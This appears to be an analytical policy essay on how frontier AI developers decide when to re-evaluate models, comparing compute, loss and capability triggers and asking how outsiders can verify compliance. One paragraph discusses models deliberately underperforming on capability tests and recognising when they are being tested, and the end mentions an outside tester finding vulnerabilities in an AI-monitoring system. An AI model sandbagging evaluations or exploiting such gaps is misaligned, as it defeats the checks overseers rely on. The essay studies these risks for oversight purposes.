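Cotra writes that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. If that means every seven months, they grew about 1.8-fold in six months, which is as much as they now grow in three. Anthropic lengthened its re-testing interval from three months to six in October 2024, and the pace has roughly doubled since then. The interval would have to go back to about three months to give the same protection as six months did on the earlier trend.

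The calculation follows the best model of the day, not one company's models, and mostly covers software tasks with answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on METR's new tasks involving judgement. For example, METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful. A computer can check whether a model has broken into a system, so the fast pace is probably a fair guide for hacking. It is less clear that the same pace applies to growing a dangerous organism in a laboratory.

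### Domain tests, elicitation and models that recognise tests

Short automated tests of a dangerous ability avoid several of these problems because they are quick and measure what the developer is worried about. The best example is OpenAI's hacking challenges, which showed the jump of late 2025. But such tests can soon become too easy to measure further gains. The score on the hacking challenges was already 76%, so another gain half as large as that jump would bring it to about 100%. Anthropic's quick biology tests had already become too easy in much the same way.

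The result also depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities. The one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration was WeirdML, a programming benchmark that gives a model five attempts and no outside tools. Reasoning models may have improved less at that kind of work, and Epoch cautions that it had only about a year of earlier data. But a restrictive test may also hide abilities that depend on tools and repeated attempts. A company that ran its preliminary check under similar restrictions might find no material change, even though customers with better agent software would find the model much more capable.

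Tests can also overstate what a model can do. According to METR's *Notes*, people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the fixes by recent AI agents that passed the automated tests of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long when extrapolated from benchmark scores as the ones OpenAI observed in its own research work. Such overestimates are a serious problem for forecasts, but in an evaluation trigger they only lead to an unnecessary evaluation.

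A model that deliberately did badly would be a more serious problem, because the trigger would fail when it was most needed. Also in METR's notes, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents investigate 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. This suggests that a model with a reason to hold back might be able to tell when to do so, though it is not evidence that models can tell a capability test from real use, or that any of them held back. Pretraining loss is probably harder to manipulate, since it averages a model's predictions over a whole body of text instead of depending on a few attempts at a task.

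The third premise is therefore only partly true. Capability tests detect large jumps, including the ones that compute triggers missed. They are unreliable for detecting small improvements, when scores are near the maximum, and when testers do too little to draw out what a model can do.

### Adding a trigger or replacing one

The measures fail in different places:

| Change in the model | FLOP count | Effective compute, from loss | General index | Domain test |
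|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much larger pretraining run, still under way | Registers it | Registers it | Unreliable before post-training | Unreliable before post-training |
| Better data or algorithms, same FLOP | Misses it | Registers it | Registers large gains | Registers relevant gains |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Registers only the compute used | Hardly registers it | Registers it | Registers relevant gains |
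| New tools or longer reasoning | Misses it | Misses it | Depends on the test's limits | Depends on the test's limits |
| Gain in one dangerous ability only | Usually misses it | Usually misses it | May miss it | Registers it |

If a company runs a full evaluation whenever either its compute trigger or its capability trigger is met, adding the capability trigger can help it catch more dangerous models in time, while removing the compute trigger could only make it miss some. The finding that compute misses gains from reinforcement learning is therefore a good reason to add a capability trigger, but not to drop the compute trigger. To justify dropping it, a company would have to show that it caused too many needless evaluations.

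There is now some evidence for this. In 2026 OpenAI's loss fell much faster than before while the capability indices continued on their earlier trend, so a trigger based on loss would have required more tests than the indices seemed to justify. But nobody had these data when the companies removed their figures, and the obvious response would be to raise the multiple. The extra work would also be modest, because all three companies normally test a major new model before releasing it. Most of the extra tests would be on models still in training or used only by staff, which the newer rules cover least well.

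Compute and loss are also most informative for those models. A developer can measure loss throughout a pretraining run, long before the model can use tools or follow instructions well enough for a hacking test to mean much. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Anthropic gave up this early notice when it stopped promising to test in the middle of a run.

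Kaplan was responding to Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not go past each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. So by the end of 2026 Pachocki was arguing for a measure closely related to the one OpenAI had dropped from its framework in 2025, and for the more demanding purpose of deciding when to hold back. Kaplan saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Two of these, as Lorica describes them, are that companies would push reinforcement learning harder instead, and that they would use the waiting time to find better training methods. Mowshowitz adds that loss leaves out "at least half the picture", and that differences in data and in how models split up text make it hard to compare companies.

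These objections have much less force against an evaluation trigger. A company that reaches a trigger only has to run some tests, so it has less reason to find a way round it than it would with a limit, which would force it to stop. The company also compares its models only with its own earlier ones, on a text of its choosing, so it doesn't matter if a rival's figures are on a different scale. A second trigger, based on capability, would be meant to catch what the company gained from reinforcement learning in the meantime.

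## Can outsiders check a trigger that rests on the developer's judgement?

Henry Papadatos complained that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it, and Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's framework a "trust us" document. Behind both complaints is an argument about credibility:

1. A voluntary commitment restrains a company only if others can tell when the company breaks it.
2. Others can tell when a company breaks a numerical rule.
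3. They cannot tell when it breaks a rule that depends on its own judgement.
4. A company under competitive pressure will judge in its own favour.

If this argument is right, a company that replaces a fixed trigger with a judgement-based one still appears to have a commitment, but one that has lost most of its force. The argument overrates the old numbers, though, because the public could hardly check those either. Employees and auditors could, and some kinds of judgement are much easier to check than others.

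### What a visible breach is worth

If a company's staff think a promise is sensible, the company can keep it even when nobody can check. Checking matters to people who don't already trust the company. Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, accepted this point in *The Checklist* (2024), an essay on what the company would have to get right. He warned that commitments that are too vague "build less trust in our safety practices" and are a poor demonstration to others.

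Competitors also need evidence that a company is following its safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, argue that publishing such evidence could reduce the pressure on companies to release untested models. Even if a company keeps its promise, that does little to slow a race when rivals can't verify it.

Still, developers may break a commitment even when everyone can see the breach. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework promised to share evaluation results. A visible breach can be penalised, but someone has to impose the penalty. California's law now provides for one, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a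 violation.

### Who could check the old numbers

Each developer calculated effective compute privately, by its own method, and none of the three companies promised to publish the values. When Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 had not met its 4-fold condition, it published that conclusion but not the multiple. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compared the companies' commitments, cited no measured value in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, and objected that inferring effective compute from benchmarks gives a noisy answer.

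An outsider could have tried to estimate the rise. Suppose the outsider can work out each of two models' training compute to within a factor of 2, and the gain from better algorithms to within a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, they combine on a logarithmic scale:

√((ln 2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)²) ≈ 1.06

This corresponds to a factor of about 2.9. An estimated 4-fold rise could then be anything from 1.4-fold to 11.6-fold, and the outsider could be confident that a model had passed the 4-fold mark only if the estimate was near 12-fold. Even then, the outsider would have to know that the company had not run the tests privately.

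The time limits were simpler, but outsiders could not check whether a company had met them, because the public sees only when a model is released. Anthropic's own review found that a 2024 evaluation was three days late, and because the rule set a date, nobody inside the company could argue otherwise.

Homewood and colleagues describe a gap in knowledge between the people who carry out a safety framework and nearly everyone else, including the board, senior management and employees on other projects. A numerical trigger helps close that gap inside the company, because a director who knows nothing about machine learning can ask whether effective compute has risen fourfold since the last test, and will notice if the answer is evasive.

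| Trigger | The public | An auditor with access to records | An employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold rise in effective compute | Could detect only gross breaches | Could repeat the calculation and question the choice of data | Could prove a breach with the figures |
| Full evaluation every three months | Could check only if the company published the dates | Could check | Could prove a breach with the dates |
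| Published report every three to six months | Can check | Can check | Can check |
| "Material" increase in performance | Can compare published benchmark scores | Can check whether staff made the comparison, and how | Can dispute the conclusion |
| Belief that an increase could undermine the case for accepting the risk | Cannot check | Can check whether staff recorded reasons | Can dispute the conclusion |

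An employee who can prove a breach also needs a safe way to report it. METR's comparison of company policies quotes Anthropic's 2025 promises that staff could report non-compliance anonymously and that non-disparagement agreements would not stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic at 90% for such protections. They scored OpenAI at 25% because it had a whistleblowing policy but did not commit to protecting staff from retaliation. OpenAI's old doubling rule may therefore have been less useful to its employees than its precision suggests.

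### Judgements that leave evidence

The table shows that Google DeepMind's rule of September 2025, which called for a new assessment after any material increase in performance, was in one respect easier for the public to check than the 6-fold interval the company had aimed for in 2024. Companies publish benchmark scores to sell their models. If Google DeepMind had advertised a large improvement in programming and then found that nothing material had changed, customers could have pointed out the contradiction.

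According to METR, G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, presumes that its model is below a capability threshold if the model scores lower on relevant open benchmarks than another organisation's model that testers have definitively placed below that threshold. Someone must judge which benchmarks are relevant, but outsiders could repeat most of the comparison once G42 released the model and named the benchmarks.

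Google DeepMind's second condition, added in April 2026, leaves outsiders much less evidence to check, because it concerns what the company believes about its own argument. OpenAI's condition, a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, has the same weakness. Outsiders may think a company's estimate is foolish, but they can't show that the company believed something different.

Publishing the reasons helps outsiders check how strong the developer's argument is, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports showed, but this is different from checking whether the developer broke its policy. Even if METR showed that Anthropic's argument was weak, Anthropic would still have complied with its policy.

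### Do companies judge in their own favour?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing competitors' actions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting alternative.

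This is good evidence that competition affects which promises companies make, but weaker evidence that they misapply the promises they still have. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each made an inconvenient finding. OpenAI found that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 4.1 when its policy did not require it to.

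Outsiders see a biased sample of these decisions, because companies usually publish results when they decide to test but may leave no trace when they decide not to. Suppose a company runs full evaluations on four of its twelve updates in a year and skips them for the other eight. The public sees four careful reports, but can't tell from them whether the company was right to skip all eight or should have tested two of them.

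The argument holds even if companies are honest. The people deciding whether an improvement is material often know what a full evaluation would cost and when the launch is due. Even a small bias could change their decision in close cases, where a judgement-based trigger gives them the most discretion.

### The LeCun test

Stein-Perlman took the LeCun test from Bowman's essay. Bowman asked readers to imagine that another developer adopts a copy of Anthropic's policy as binding and puts someone in charge who thinks the dangers are mostly nonsense. A well-written policy should still make that developer behave safely, or at least ensure that the developer fails "in a very visible and accountable way".

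Under Anthropic's 2023 rule, which had a 4-fold compute trigger and a three-month trigger, such a sceptic could delay the compute trigger by choosing a measure on which new models look only slightly better, but could not delay the three-month trigger this way. The sceptic would probably run cheap, half-hearted tests, but would either run them on time or break the rule in a way that any employee could prove by checking the dates. The rule therefore passes the test on timing but does badly on the quality of the evaluation.

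Google DeepMind's two-part test of April 2026 depends partly on whether the company believes an improvement could undermine its case for accepting the risks. To the sceptic, who never thought the risks were serious, no improvement seems likely to undermine that case. The sceptic could honestly conclude this about every update and skip every full evaluation without breaking the rule. Only the separate rule for new frontier models would still apply, and it has an exemption for low-risk releases.

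Google DeepMind's previous rule would have bound a sceptic more effectively, because it depended on whether the model's performance had increased materially. Someone who thinks AI risk is nonsense can still judge that from benchmark scores, without deciding whether the model is dangerous. A company that wants a judgement-based trigger to bind people less worried than those who wrote it should make the trigger depend on capability and leave the question of danger to the evaluation.

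Failures of either company's rule are hard for outsiders to see, because Anthropic did not have to publish its measurement of effective compute and Google DeepMind does not have to publish its assessment of material change. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", but a rule isn't very exportable if it works only while conscientious people apply it.

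### The cost of premature precision

Bowman also gave the opposing argument, that a company whose commitments are too detailed too early may misjudge where the important work will be and bind itself to "needless costly busywork". Anthropic had made a similar point in its first policy, comparing the task to "building the airplane while flying it". Biosafety levels cover dangerous organisms that already exist, whereas the higher AI Safety Levels were for systems that nobody had yet built. Anthropic therefore expected any attempt to define them all in 2023 to go out of date quickly.

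One participant in the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* first complained that the new security standard was too vague to pass the LeCun test, then changed their mind. They decided that tying a company to particular protections would waste resources, since nobody yet knew which ones would matter most. They thought a company should instead commit to a standard and work out how to meet it, and added that strong commitments of this kind need external auditing.

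This argument is persuasive for safeguards. If a company promises in 2023 to install one kind of filter and a better one appears in 2025, keeping the promise does harm. The argument is much less persuasive for evaluation triggers. Staff can order extra tests if the number is too loose, and they lose some weeks of skilled work if it is too strict.

Fixed test dates can leave too little time to improve the tests, as Anthropic found when it ran them every quarter. They can also encourage a company to do just enough to meet the deadline. A thin evaluation finished on day 90 would satisfy a three-month rule, while a good one finished on day 93 would break it. This is a reason to keep the date and add a standard for test quality, because a company that does the minimum under a fixed rule could skip the work altogether under a vague one.

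### What the ratings measured

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI made the most detailed attempt to score safety frameworks, assessing those of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%, Google DeepMind at 20% and a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could have improved a great deal by borrowing from one another.

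One of the 65 criteria concerned how often a company evaluates its models. Anthropic scored 100% because it was the only company to specify both a fixed interval and a change in compute. Naver, with its quarterly schedule, scored 90%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

The 100% score was for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, before version 3.0 removed both conditions. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment was present, not whether it was well designed, so the score is little evidence that anyone could have caught the company breaking it. Anthropic received full marks even though outsiders could not measure the compute condition and the six-month condition had no deadline.

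The overall scores are even less informative about triggers. The 65 criteria have different weights, but if they counted equally, a fall from 100% to 10% on evaluation frequency would lower a company's total by only 1.4 percentage points. For example, the study found several places where Google DeepMind's version 3.0 was weaker than version 2.0. Version 2.0 said that the company's safety case "will be updated", while version 3.0 said that it "may be updated if deemed necessary". Yet the same revision made the rule for re-testing firmer.

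METR's comparison, updated in December 2025, sets out the same 12 companies' policies clause by clause without scoring them. It lists nine of the policies as covering evaluation frequency, all except those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. At least four of those nine must therefore have scored 10% or less from SaferAI. METR counted any policy that dealt with the timing of evaluations, while SaferAI looked for a regular schedule. Amazon, for instance, promises to evaluate models "on an ongoing basis" and before major updates that could meaningfully enhance their abilities. Far fewer than nine of the companies had a rule that set a date or a number.

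The Future of Life Institute's index is broader and depends more on expert opinion. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

| | SaferAI, overall | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks |
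|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |

None of the 37 indicators specifically covers when a company re-tests its models. The Future of Life Institute found that frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions, and it urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. These recommendations mainly concern the level of danger at which a company must act, so a company could follow them and still decide for itself when to re-test. The institute does address timing in one recommendation, which is that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using a model internally before staff use it widely, instead of afterwards.

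Outsiders also can't fully check the index. The institute publishes the averaged grades, the evidence and the reviewers' main comments, but keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. SaferAI published its reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so a reader who would have given 50% instead of 25% can see exactly which sentence of the framework the disagreement is about. A company could publish the reasoning behind its own testing decisions in the same way.

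In 2024, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed that experts grade frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, but they did not apply the rubric themselves. Stelling and colleagues agree that high-level criteria such as robustness identify the right properties, but object that these criteria don't specify which practices would satisfy them. Their own checklist is easier to apply consistently, and it rewards companies for putting things in writing. Both kinds of rating rely mainly on the company's text, so neither can show whether the company skipped an evaluation that its own rule required.

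### What each remedy would let outsiders verify

A company that wants to keep some discretion can still make its decisions easier to check.

| Remedy | What the public could verify | What would still require inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every trigger decision, with reasons | That the company made a decision, when, and on what stated grounds | Whether unpublished results support those grounds |
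| Set numerical capability tests in advance | The scores of released models | The scores of unreleased models |
| Add a fixed limit beside the judgement | Whether the company met a published deadline | Whether the evaluation was thorough |
| Commission a third-party compliance review | Whatever the company or reviewer discloses | Whether the judgements themselves were sound |

**Publishing every decision** about whether to re-test a model would reveal skipped evaluations, which otherwise leave no trace. For each new version, the company would name the last model it fully evaluated, list the comparisons it made, and explain why a full evaluation was or was not due. This would usually take a page, and the company would have to produce most of the material anyway to make the decision. It could withhold details that would help someone build a weapon. Google DeepMind came close to this when it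 explained that it had relied on the evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro for the weaker Gemini 3 Flash. The practice would be more useful if it were compulsory, because explaining only the easy decisions would create another biased sample.

Publishing the reasons for each decision also lets readers check the combined effect of several updates. If a company judges six updates in a row to be immaterial, readers can add up the gains and ask whether the total is immaterial too.

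Outsiders can repeat a numerical capability test. Magic's trigger, for example, is a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public programming benchmark that anyone with access to a released model can run. Tying the trigger to scores that the company advertises also helps, because a company that wanted to avoid an evaluation would have to tell customers that its model had improved less.

The test needs enough tasks. Suppose a company promises a full evaluation whenever a model scores ten percentage points higher than the last one it fully tested, and the score rises from 55% to 65%. If an outsider runs both models on 200 tasks and their results are independent, the measured rise will fall between about 0 and 20 points in 95% of attempts. With 2,000 tasks, the range narrows to between 7 and 13 points. A small test would leave the company and its critics arguing about luck. (Benchmarks also become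 too easy, as the previous section described, so the company would have to replace them from time to time.)

Developers can also remove numbers they set in advance. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, released that July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. These were thresholds for danger, not evaluation triggers, but the same point applies to both. The figures did not bind xAI, but they allowed critics to see that a model had exceeded them and that the company had then removed them, which would not have been possible with the word "material".

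**A fixed limit** would do most to contain a bad judgement. The company would still decide case by case whether an update needs a full evaluation, but it would run one at least every three months, or after every doubling of plain training compute. The limit would cap how long a mistaken judgement could last, though a company with good judgement would run a few more evaluations than it needed. A time limit is better for the public, provided that the company publishes when it finished each evaluation. A compute limit is better for an auditor, who can compare it with the company's computing records, and it can cover a training run that the public doesn't know about. The EU Code of Practice already combines a judgement about material change with a six-month deadline for the most capable models, but the resulting reports go to the AI Office, which can check compliance on the public's behalf.

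**A third-party compliance review** would give outside reviewers access to evidence that the public can't see. Homewood and colleagues define it as an independent assessment of whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough. In the minimalist version they describe, an accounting firm looks at documents such as organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place. In the comprehensive version, the firm works with subject experts, examines internal reports and technical systems, and checks a detailed list of controls, while the company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

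Only the stronger versions would help outsiders check an evaluation trigger. An organisation chart shows who decides whether a model needs testing, but not what they decided about a model released in May. A reviewer would need the internal record of each decision and, for a compute trigger, the measurements used to make it. The reviewer could then check whether staff compared the model with the right predecessor, whether the responsible person approved the conclusion before the release, and whether anyone rewrote the reasons afterwards.

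Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that people perform better when they expect an audit, and that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. They also acknowledge risks. One study they cite found that third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A review also requires money and staff time, and a mistaken favourable result could create a false sense of security. Companies can reduce these risks by limiting what each reviewer sees and logging the files they open, which is ordinary practice in other sensitive industries.

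Anthropic provides for more outside checking than most developers. Its policy calls for a third party to review its procedural compliance about once a year, and Williams and Freund report that the 2026 rewrite kept this provision. They add that Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with staff who have regular clearance, which gives more employees a chance to notice a bad argument. SaferAI, which disclosed that it had contributed to G42's framework, scored Anthropic at 75% for external audit, behind G42 at 90%. But none of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

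The yearly schedule is also a weakness. A company that releases a model every two months makes about six trigger decisions between reviews, and the reviewer may not see the earliest until almost a year later. If the company skipped a required evaluation, the model may have been in use for almost a year by the time the reviewer finds out.

A compliance review also cannot establish whether a judgement was right. Anthropic's 2025 policy restricted its annual review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Applied to Google DeepMind's two-part test, such a review could confirm only that staff had considered whether an improvement might undermine the case for accepting the risks. To assess their conclusion, a reviewer needs technical expertise and permission to disagree. METR had some of both in early 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's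 internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities that an auditor working from a list of controls might have missed.
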